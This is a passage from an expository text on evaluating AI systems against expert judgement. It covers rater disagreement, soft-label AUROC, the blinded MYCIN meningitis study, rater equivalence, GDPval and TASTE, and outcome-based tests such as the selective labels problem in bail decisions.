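The researchers also formed every possible panel of three from the five specialists who had read all the recordings. Between 4 and 18 recordings were positive, depending on the panel. The system's median sensitivity was 71%, compared with 50% for the specialists outside the panel, but its specificity was lower (93.9% compared with 98.4%), so part of its advantage in sensitivity may come from a lower threshold. It flagged 43 recordings, including 7 of the 8 chosen by the full majority. The other 36 were false alarms for status epilepticus, though most showed some other abnormality, which makes them less wasteful.

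Restricting the test to clear cases would not have helped much. At least 80% of the specialists agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but only two of those were positive. The system detected both, but two cases are far too few to establish its sensitivity.

### Removing experts and adding the system's vote

Some researchers deal with disagreement by removing the experts who agree least with the others. Yoshimizu, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection and Quantification of Bleeding*, asked five surgeons to outline the bleeding in 60 images from endoscopic spine operations. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical. The average score for pairs of surgeons was 0.66. The researchers then kept only the three surgeons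 who agreed best, which raised the average to 0.78.

The two excluded surgeons had disagreed with the other three in opposite directions. Compared with the consensus of those three on whether an image showed bleeding, one had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 100%, and the other had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 43%. They may have had different thresholds for calling a red area bleeding. The figures can't show that either was wrong, because the standard came from the three surgeons who stayed.

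Removing some of the surgeons made the model's task clearer, but it also made the experts seem to agree more than they did. Yoshimizu and colleagues defended the model's specificity of 60% as within the range of expert judgement because one surgeon's was 43%, but they had dropped that surgeon. They also wrote that the model's median Dice score of 0.79 was close to the surgeons' 0.78. However, their results give 0.78 as an average, and the model's average was 0.67, about the same as the original five surgeons' 0.66. Even this comparison is rough, because the model's figure covers only images in which a surgeon had marked bleeding.

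According to the paper's methods, the researchers also decided when to stop training by checking the model against the surgeons' outlines, which would give the model a further advantage. They acknowledge that selecting the surgeons may have introduced "reference standard inflation bias". Dropping an expert is easier to justify if evidence from outside the panel, such as poor results on confirmed cases, shows that the expert is unreliable.

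Testers can also favour a system by including its own answers in the reference standard. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, compared AI software with 11 radiologists on X-rays of 40 dogs and 10 cats. They concluded that the software performed almost as well as the best radiologist. In a commentary with the same title, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) objected that the researchers had used the software's answers to help decide which findings were abnormal.

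Each case had fewer than six radiologists on average, so adding the software's vote could change the final answer. Suppose six radiologists are each equally likely to call a finding normal or abnormal. They will tie 31% of the time, and the software will then break the tie, so its answer will count as correct. Even if the software guessed, it would match the final answer on 66% of such findings. Its vote would change nothing on findings where the radiologists largely agree.

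The radiologists had the same advantage, because their own votes counted too. Removing only the software's vote would therefore have favoured them. Leaving out the vote of whoever was being scored, as in the EEG study, would have been fairer.

Joslyn and colleagues also objected that 84% of the findings were normal by the panel's standard, so anyone who called every finding normal would have been 84% accurate. They noted that the software was better at recognising normal findings than abnormal ones, with a sensitivity of only 69%. They also objected that the researchers had counted insignificant abnormalities as abnormal, which penalised radiologists who ignored them as they would at work.

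### Scoring against one rater at a time

Every method so far produces a single answer for each case and discards the size of the majority. Resnick and colleagues argue that for many tasks testers should score the system against individual raters, one at a time, and average the scores instead of combining the raters' answers.

Suppose a platform wants to remove abusive comments. In a set of 100, 95% of people consider each of 40 comments abusive, and only 55% consider each of the other 60 abusive. System A flags the 40 clear ones and leaves the other 60. System B does the reverse.

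| | Score against the majority of a very large panel | Average score against one rater at a time |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 65% |
| System B | 60% | 35% |

The majority label for all 100 comments is "abusive", so B scores higher because it flags more of them. But B leaves up the comments that nearly everyone objects to, while A leaves up only comments that 45% of people consider acceptable. Scoring against individual judgements reflects this difference, because each answer earns credit in proportion to the number of people who agree with it.

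Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against one rater at a time, rather than against the raters' combined judgement, if the task lacks either objectivity or equanimity. A task has objectivity if each case has a true answer that doesn't depend on what the raters think. It has equanimity if a mistake does the same harm whether the case was obvious or borderline.

The argument is strongest for tasks with no correct answer beyond people's opinions, such as judging whether a joke is funny. The average score then estimates how often a randomly chosen person would agree with the system. When there is a true answer but obvious mistakes are worse, the recommendation is more a matter of convenience. For example, a hospital may face more blame for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have found than one that 60% would have found. Other weightings are possible, but this one needs only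 the raters' answers.

A missed tumour harms the patient equally either way, so both properties hold. The tester should then use a biopsy or some other confirmation. If no confirmation is available, even the method that Resnick and colleagues recommend has no theoretical justification, as they admit.

A larger panel can still mislead, even though its majority is usually closer to the truth. A constructed example with two systems and three kinds of case shows this. In the example, raters recognise the true answer 96% of the time for one kind, 90% for another and 54% for the third.

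| Scored against | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| One rater | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| Majority of three raters | 63.1% | 63.3% |

The panel ranks the worse system higher, while a single rater gets the order right, but the margins are so small that a real test would need an enormous number of cases to detect them. More important in practice, a real difference of ten points almost disappears under both methods. Much of the better system's advantage is on cases that raters can barely judge, so scoring against their answers captures little of it.

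Scoring a system against individual raters also has drawbacks. If 60% of raters say yes in every case, no system can score more than 60%, so its score is hard to interpret until people have been scored the same way. Rater equivalence builds on that comparison by giving the number of raters needed to match the system's score. Scoring against individuals counts a careless click as a valid opinion, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that such slips can bias the score.

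### Soft labels

A soft label records the split in the experts' answers without requiring a separate score for each expert. If four out of five experts say yes, the label is 0.8. On simple accuracy, a system that answers yes scores 0.8 against this label, which is also its average score against the five experts. Soft labels also work with measures that use a system's ranking of cases.

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, give a soft version of AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. Let p be the share of experts who call a case positive. The tester ranks the cases from the highest system score to the lowest and takes every pair in which case j ranks above case i:

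soft AUROC = sum of pⱼ × (1 − pᵢ) over those pairs / (sum of all p × sum of all (1 − p))

A pair adds most to the score when the experts agree that the higher-ranked case is positive and the lower-ranked one is negative. If every label is 0 or 1, the formula gives the ordinary AUROC.

Suppose five experts read four X-rays. All five call A positive, three call B positive, two call C positive and none call D positive. The soft labels are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. They add up to 2, and so do the values of 1 − p, so the denominator is 4. If a system ranks the X-rays A, C, B, D, the pairs contribute:

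- A above C: 1 × 0.6 = 0.60
- A above B: 1 × 0.4 = 0.40
- C above B: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- A, C and B above D: 1 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.00

The total is 3.16, and 3.16/4 = 0.79. The ordinary AUROC uses majority labels, so it treats A and B as certainly positive and C and D as certainly negative.

| System's ranking | Ordinary AUROC | Soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.75 | 0.79 |
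| B, D, A, C | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The last two rankings have the same ordinary AUROC because each puts one majority-negative X-ray above one majority-positive X-ray. Their soft AUROC differs, because swapping B and C reverses two X-rays that divided the experts, while putting D above A reverses two on which they were unanimous. Even the best ranking has a soft AUROC below 1 here, because no ranking can agree with every expert when the experts disagree.

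Lionetti and colleagues also write the formula in a form that pairs each case with itself. With soft labels, this form gives a higher score, by 0.12 in every row of the example. The ranking of the systems doesn't change, but testers should state which form they used so that readers can compare scores between studies.

The researchers compared four image-recognition networks on several medical image collections to see whether soft labels change rankings. On VinDr, a set of chest X-rays with three expert readings per image, AUROC changed most for collapsed lungs.

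| Network | Ordinary AUROC | Soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.958 (1st) | 0.903 (3rd) |
| VGG-16 | 0.928 (2nd) | 0.924 (1st) |
| ViT-base | 0.915 (3rd) | 0.912 (2nd) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.877 (4th) | 0.866 (4th) |

A hospital's choice between these networks would depend on which measure it used. But VGG-16 came first by both measures for the other four VinDr findings. The researchers also reranked ten models from a public competition based on CheXpert. The top model for enlarged hearts fell to sixth, but its soft AUROC of 0.832 was only 0.004 below the new leader's. The top model stayed the same for three of the other four findings.

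Soft labels may also make rankings more stable. Lionetti and colleagues redrew the experts' answers at random 1,000 times and checked how much the order of the networks changed. The soft version was significantly more stable in three of nine tasks for AUROC and more stable in eight for average precision, which gives more weight to the cases a network ranks highest.

### Why a share of votes is not a probability of disease

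If three of five experts judge that disease is present, the soft label is 0.6, but this does not mean that the chance of disease is 60%. If each expert has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability of disease can be calculated in the same way as in the Dawid-Skene model.

| Experts who say yes | Soft label | Probability if 10% of patients have the disease | Probability if 50% do |
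|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The same votes can therefore mean very different things in a screening programme and a specialist hospital. They are also weaker evidence if the experts tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always did, a unanimous yes would be no stronger evidence than a single yes. Where 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with a unanimous yes would then have a 50% probability of having it, compared with more than 99.9% if the experts' mistakes were unrelated. Thresholds can also distort the label, since experts who all put a patient's risk at 30% may all vote no.

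This limits what calibration to soft labels means. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied methods that adjust a trained model's confidence. In a simulation where people split 70 to 30 on one group of cases, a standard method using majority labels cut the calibration error against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%. But the error against individual answers rose from 6.3% to 9.6%, because the method pushed the model towards certainty on cases that divided people. Adjusting the model to the full distribution of answers reduced the error against individual answers on four test collections. Using one randomly chosen answer per case worked about as well, so testers may not need a large panel for every case.

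Tao and colleagues call an answer drawn from the annotators' votes the "true label". That is reasonable when the question is how people would interpret a sentence, but in medicine it can be misleading. A system perfectly calibrated to such labels can correctly report that 60% of dermatologists would call a lesion malignant, even if only half of the lesions with that split are malignant.

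## Experts as blinded judges and as the level to beat

Experts acting as judges can accept more than one answer to the same question, which suits decisions such as the choice of a drug. But judges who know that an answer came from a computer may treat it differently, and an approval rate means little without the rate a good doctor would get for comparison. MYCIN's developers ran into both problems when testing their antibiotics program and redesigned the test to address them.

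### The first two MYCIN studies

In the first study, described in *The Problem of Evaluation*, five specialists from Stanford's infectious diseases division reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in their blood. Each specialist ran one case through the program and read printouts of the other 14. The approval rate was just under 75%.

The developers thought this was too low. They wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients. But they had reasons to doubt the result. The specialists knew they were assessing a program, and seemed to apply different and perhaps stricter standards than they would to a human consultant. They complained that a printout gave them no feel for the patient. They also worked at the university where the program was built, and doctors elsewhere might prescribe differently.

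For the second study, the team recruited five evaluators from Stanford and five from other centres, and gave them the patients' charts instead of printouts. Some took more than a year to return their forms. Approval was again about 75%, although the developers had improved the program considerably since the first study. The evaluators still knew that the advice came from a computer, and one commented that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Because the experts differed so much among themselves, the team began to wonder whether any prescriber could score much higher than 75%.

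### The blinded meningitis study

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a third study designed to answer that question. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous case. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student read the same summaries that MYCIN received, and each prescribed a treatment. They had no time limit and could consult any reference book. With MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

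Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, acted as judges. The researchers asked them to write down their own choice for each patient, then to classify each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format. The judges didn't know who had written them, or that one prescriber was a program.

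| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which at least five of the eight judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
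| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. *The Problem of Evaluation* mentions faculty ratings of up to 70–80%, but the best specialist received 62.5% in the published results.

MYCIN's approval fell from 75% for blood infections to 65% for meningitis, but 65% was a good result compared with the faculty's scores. Without the human prescribers, the team might have concluded that MYCIN was worse at meningitis. The student and the resident scored well below most of the specialists, which suggests that the judges could tell better prescribing from worse, at least when the difference was large.

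The studies don't show how much difference the blinding made, because the disease, the patients and the judges all changed between the second study and the third. To measure it, the researchers would have had to tell some of the judges which prescriptions came from the program. But because the judges were blinded, MYCIN's good result can't have come from enthusiasm for computers, and nobody could have blamed a poor result on prejudice against them.

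MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, and in at least one of them the result is weak evidence about the quality of its advice. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, it prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four rejected penicillin alone and wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. The study counted an even split as a failure.

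### What ten cases cannot show

MYCIN led the average faculty specialist by 7.6 ratings and the best specialist by two. Each patient contributed eight ratings, so replacing one patient could have eliminated even the larger lead.

Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the ten included the student and the resident. The test also appears to have compared the totals each prescriber received from the eight judges, so it allowed for chance in who the judges were but not in which ten patients the physician chose.

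The count of missed pathogens depends even more on individual patients. Five of the seven misses came from one patient with tuberculous meningitis, and without that patient only the student would have missed anything. MYCIN missed nothing, but a program that misses a treatable pathogen in one patient in four would still miss none in ten patients about 6% of the time. Yu and colleagues had also tested the program on several hundred other cases, but without this comparison.

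The last column also shows that the judges' approval did not always match the laboratory result. Faculty 1 and 2 each failed to cover a treatable pathogen, yet both scored higher than the three colleagues who covered every one. The judges may also have been weighing the harm of unnecessary drugs, so the mismatch isn't necessarily an error on their part. The patients' own doctors covered every treatable pathogen, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

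### How often the judges agreed

Later in 1979, Reed Letsinger, a graduate student, reanalysed the ratings for the MYCIN team. Two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. The judges accepted 53.5% of the prescriptions overall, so chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.18.

The eight judges failed to reach a two-thirds majority either way on 53 of the 100 prescriptions. If each had decided by tossing a coin, the expected number would have been 71.

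Letsinger also looked for judges who contradicted themselves. In 15 ratings, a judge rejected a treatment identical to his own recommendation. In another 22, a judge gave different ratings to identical treatments for the same patient. Together these are 4.6% of the 800 ratings. Some of the contradictions may have come from the form, which gave doses as well as drugs, although the judges were told to rate only the choice of drug. The check also finds only contradictions on a single patient, so it can't show whether a judge would have changed his mind a month later.

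Differences in leniency didn't explain the disagreement. Pairs of judges with similar approval rates agreed hardly more often than other pairs (the correlation was 0.04). Such differences also explained little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Letsinger found only slight signs of rival schools of thought among the judges. The ten prescriptions for each patient contained an average of 4.2 different treatments, so the 100 prescriptions amounted to about 42 separate questions.

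He also scored the judges in the same way as the prescribers. When a judge's own recommendation matched one of the ten prescriptions, the score was based on how many of the other judges had accepted that prescription. The judges averaged 69.9%, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN. By this measure, MYCIN did better than the Stanford specialists but ranked only in the middle of the national panel.

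But the judges' scores are probably too high. They could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own, and the list may have reminded them of options they would otherwise have missed. Nine of their 80 recommendations matched none of the prescriptions, so Letsinger could not score them, and those were probably among the least popular.

### A blinded test with no human answers

Some recent studies have blinded their judges, as the MYCIN evaluation did, but have not included human prescribers for comparison. Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, asked three cancer specialists to rate the answers of five AI systems to 50 questions about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers removed the systems' names and standardised the layout, but told the specialists that every answer came from an AI system. The blinding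 therefore prevented the specialists from favouring particular systems, but a general suspicion of AI could still have affected their ratings.

The top system, HopeAI, scored 82.0% for accuracy, but the specialists considered its answers ready for clinical use without editing only 25.3% of the time. No doctor answered the same questions, so nobody knows what a doctor would have scored, and the specialists may simply have been hard to satisfy. They disagreed about readiness on 64% of HopeAI's answers, which, combined with the 25.3% approval rate, means that all three approved at most two of the 50. At least one author is affiliated with HopeAI's maker, which makes an outside comparison even more desirable.

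### Agreeing with experts as well as they agree with each other

The MYCIN team was reassured that the judges rated human specialists no higher than the program. Researchers now commonly make a more general version of this argument, that a system performs at expert level if it agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another.

The argument works under certain conditions. Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, each expert is right with probability c, the system is right with probability s, and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. Two people agree if they are both right or both wrong, so:

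agreement between two experts = c² + (1 − c)²

agreement between the system and an expert = sc + (1 − s)(1 − c)

The first minus the second is:

gap = (c − s)(2c − 1)

If experts are right more than half the time, the gap is zero only when the system is exactly as accurate as they are. A worse system will fail the test and a better one will pass. However, the factor 2c − 1 shrinks the gap when experts are unreliable. The table shows this for a system that is 10 percentage points less accurate than the experts in every row. The last column gives how many cases are needed for the gap to be twice the typical chance error in the system's result.

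| Accuracy of each expert | Accuracy of the system | Agreement between experts | Agreement of the system with an expert | Gap | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 9 points | 75 |
| 80% | 70% | 68% | 62% | 6 points | 260 |
| 60% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 2 points | 2,500 |

The less experts agree with one another, the easier it is for a system to match their level of agreement. The system in the last row decides by coin toss, yet a study of a few hundred cases would probably find no significant difference between it and the experts. The MYCIN judges were slightly more consistent, but a coin toss would still have matched each judge half the time, only nine percentage points less often than the judges agreed with one another.

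The test can also go wrong when experts' mistakes are related. If all experts make the same mistake on 20% of cases and are right on the rest, they agree with one another 100% of the time, while a perfect system agrees with them on only 80% and fails the test. The test instead favours a system that has learned the most common opinion. When a panel is divided, such a system can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, whether or not the majority is right.

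Raw agreement is especially misleading when positive cases are rare. Suppose two experts each flag 10 of 100 recordings as seizures, with only 4 in common. They agree on 88 recordings. A system that never flags anything agrees with either expert on 90, so it appears better than an expert. Kappa avoids this error, because it is 0.33 between the two experts and 0 between the system and either expert.

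Resnick and colleagues warn about another unfair comparison, in which the system is scored against a panel's majority but the experts are scored against one another. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, two experts will agree on 68% of cases. An equally accurate system will agree with the majority of five experts on about 77%, because the majority is right more often than a single expert. The nine-point advantage comes entirely from the easier target. A fair comparison scores the system and the experts against the same people, as the blinded MYCIN study did.

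Even when a system passes a fair test against expert judgement, the result is evidence that it agrees with the experts, not that it is correct. Mermel would therefore reserve words such as "accuracy" for tests against a true reference standard. According to Mermel, the medical, laboratory and regulatory community decides what counts as one, so both kinds of test depend on professional opinion. But the profession's opinion that a biopsy is a good way to find cancer rests on much more evidence than three radiologists' opinion of one scan.

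### Rater equivalence

Matching one expert may not be enough if a hospital or a platform would otherwise ask several people. Resnick and colleagues therefore ask how many raters it would take to match the system. For each item, they set one person's answer aside and combine the answers of a panel of one, two, three or more of the other raters. Then they score both the system's answer and each panel's combined answer against the one they set aside. The power curve plots the panel's score against its size. The system's rater equivalence is the smallest panel size at which the curve reaches the system's score.

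Suppose a platform needs a yes or no for each comment. For half of the comments, 80% of people would say yes, and for the other half, 80% would say no. The panel votes, and a coin flip breaks any tie.

| People on the panel | Chance that the panel agrees with one more person |
|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 50.0% |
| 1 or 2 | 68.0% |
| 3 or 4 | 73.8% |
| 5 or 6 | 76.5% |
| 7 or 8 | 78.0% |
| No limit | 80.0% |

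A second person adds nothing here, because a coin toss decides whenever the two disagree. A system that scores 75% falls between the panels of four and five people. Its rater equivalence is about 4.4, meaning that it does as well as a panel with five people on about 40% of the comments and four on the rest. A system that scores 59% has a rater equivalence of 0.5, so the platform could match it by having one person judge half the comments and tossing a coin for the others.

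The curve flattens as the panel grows, so small differences in score correspond to large differences in rater equivalence. In this example, a system that scores 77% matches a panel of about six people, one that scores 79% matches a panel of about ten, and no panel, however large, could match one that scores above 80%. For a high-scoring system, the estimate of rater equivalence can therefore be very uncertain even when the score is precise.

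This happened in one of the three examples that Resnick and colleagues analysed, a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Its rater equivalence was 4.24 before they calibrated its probabilities and 7.63 after, with wide confidence intervals. The program's developers had reported that it outperformed groups of three people but not groups of five. They scored it against the majority of ten people rather than against one person at a time, and used a different selection of comments.

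The second program estimated how credible people would find news events. Its rater equivalence was 0.48, so asking one person about half the events would have been more useful than running the program. The original paper reported precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) of 50–75%, and few readers could have guessed from those figures how poorly the program compared with a person.

In the third example, the "system" was voting on Reddit, which the researchers used to predict which of two images people would prefer. Its rater equivalence was 2.39, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

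The Reddit figure also depends on how the panel's answers are combined. Resnick and colleagues used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. They obtained 2.39 by estimating, from the other pairs of images, how likely the next person was to agree with the answers so far. When they used the share of votes instead, a panel of one person was always certain and scored worse than guessing. The rater equivalence rose to 11.41, nearly five times the original figure, only because this method made the panel's predictions worse.

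Rater equivalence doesn't account for the raters' expertise. A system equivalent to seven crowd workers may perform worse than one specialist. If a true answer exists and raters tend to miss it in the same way, a system equivalent to seven of them can still be wrong.

### Comparing finished work

*GDPval* (2025), a test from OpenAI, applies the blinded design to work from many occupations. One task is to prepare a profit-and-loss statement from the accounts of a music tour. Professionals in the relevant field compared an AI model's work with a human expert's and judged which was better, without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest of the seven models tested in 2025, as better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

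Blinding was harder than it had been for MYCIN, because a list of drugs can be put into a standard format without losing anything, but style is part of a report or a presentation. The researchers removed the models' names from the files and left the contents alone, so graders may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

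The 47.6% is also further from equality than it looks, because it includes ties. If a tenth of comparisons end in a tie, a model as good as the experts will win or tie 55% of the time rather than 50%.

Unreliable graders pull the result towards 50%, just as they shrink the gap in the agreement test. Suppose a model's work is better than the experts' on 20% of tasks and worse on the rest, and graders recognise the better work 70% of the time. The model will then win 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38% of the comparisons. If the graders are right only 60% of the time, it will win 44%. A score that approaches 50% may therefore mean that the model is approaching the experts, or that the graders can't tell which work is better.

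Expert graders are expensive, so later work has replaced them with AI judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses GDPval's tasks to study how much energy AI systems need for useful work, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the blinded judge. The model reached the same verdict as human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%. Three AI judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they may share the same biases.

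### When the system is the judge

Nobody can say for certain which of two untested research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. The experts' judgements are both the reference standard and the level to beat.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A model's task is to pick the better of two proposals.

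At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another written for the same question, others shared that preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why. Some disagreements came from mistakes. In 17% a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from the different weight that researchers gave to importance, novelty and feasibility.

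Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest of those preferences, because if they had used them all, a model that guessed would have scored three points below expert level.

| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
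| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Confidence and the size of the difference accounted for most of the increase in agreement. Discussion on its own didn't raise agreement, and the rise from 59% to 68% among confident researchers is small enough to be due to chance. The last figure comes from only 19 comparisons.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, most of them from different questions. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. That confidence and score gap make the forced choice less artificial than it would be for two proposals of similar quality, but each correct answer is still one person's opinion.

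Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do by combining scores from different people. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. Excluding ties, the proposal with the higher score was the correct answer 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, so 77% may be a little low.

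Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs. The models and the held-out researchers were scored against the same labels, so differences in their scores don't come from having different targets. If a coin toss counts as 0 and one researcher, at 77%, counts as 1, Fable 5 has a rater equivalence of about 0.4.

The 17-point gap is probably real, but the test is too small to rank the models with much confidence. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and if 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and by the same amount in a second version of the test. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

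Some of the shortfall comes from 18 of the 92 pairs, where models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which came from different questions. This would mean that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

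A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is ten minutes per proposal in total. Their agreement might have been higher, or just different, after a day's reading.

More time would still not establish which proposals deserved to win. A model that disagrees with the researchers may have better or worse judgement than they do, but TASTE would mark it wrong either way. Baig and colleagues mention other tests of research judgement that use later citations or experimental results instead of experts' preferences.

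## Checking systems and experts against what later happened

A biopsy result, a missed court date or a cancer that appears a year later can show that the experts were wrong and the system right, or the reverse. The tester can then score both the same way.

The choice of outcomes still matters. In breast screening, radiologists find some cancers on the mammogram, while others, called interval cancers, are diagnosed before the next screening. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a recent AI model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and to 44.5% of interval cancers. If only cancers found at screening counted, the radiologists would have found every cancer by definition, and the model could at best equal them. Including interval cancers counts the radiologists' misses against them and credits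 the model with the ones it flagged. A fair comparison would also require knowing how many healthy women got the highest score.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that radiologists overlook or misread some interval cancers, but that dense tissue can hide a tumour and some cancers develop between screenings. Neither a radiologist nor a system could therefore be expected to find every interval cancer.

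### When outcomes mislead

As MYCIN's developers recognised, a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Luck evens out over enough cases, but the number needed can be large. A tester would need about 2,300 patients under each policy to tell reliably that 2% have a dangerous bleed under one and 1% under the other.

The recorded outcome may also differ from what the expert was trying to judge. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, with help from a model that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. But the workers are looking for any child at risk, and social services can help many of these children without separating the family. If a worker sends an investigator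 to such a family, a tester who counts only removals will record this correct decision as a false alarm.

Decisions can also change outcomes. For example, the investigator's visit may make the child safer. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) faced a similar difficulty in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, a study of how radiologists used an AI system that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of these later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan within 30 days, and they were probably not typical.

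### The selective labels problem

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A court learns whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In a hypothetical example, a judge decides whether to release or jail 200 defendants. An algorithm has only their records, which divide them into two groups of 100.

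| Record | Released by the judge | Released and missed court | Jailed by the judge | Would have missed court if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier missed dates | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | Unknown |
| Earlier missed dates | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | Unknown |

The judge releases 130 people, and 28 of them miss court. Following the algorithm would mean jailing 20 of the 50 people the judge released from the second group and releasing the 20 people the judge jailed from the first, so the number of releases would stay the same.

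Based on the data, jailing the 20 people from the second group should prevent about 8 missed dates if the algorithm picks them at random. Nobody can know the effect of releasing the 20 from the first group, because the judge jailed them. If they are like the 80 whom the judge released, only 2 of them will miss court, and the total will fall from 28 to 22. But the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in their records, perhaps because they had spoken of leaving the country. If 12 of them miss court, the total will rise to 32. The algorithm is better than the judge only if fewer than 8 of them would miss court.

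A tester can fill in the missing outcomes, for instance by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. However, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of doing this depends on assumptions nobody can verify. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also considers judges who see more than the algorithm does, and for that case it derives a range of possible results instead of a single figure. In the example, the total after the swap could be from 20 to 40.

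### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid guessing some of these outcomes. They used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict the risk that a defendant would miss court, the only risk New York law let judges consider.

The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognised it and still thought jail was too harsh. A yes-or-no decision alone isn't enough to tell which.

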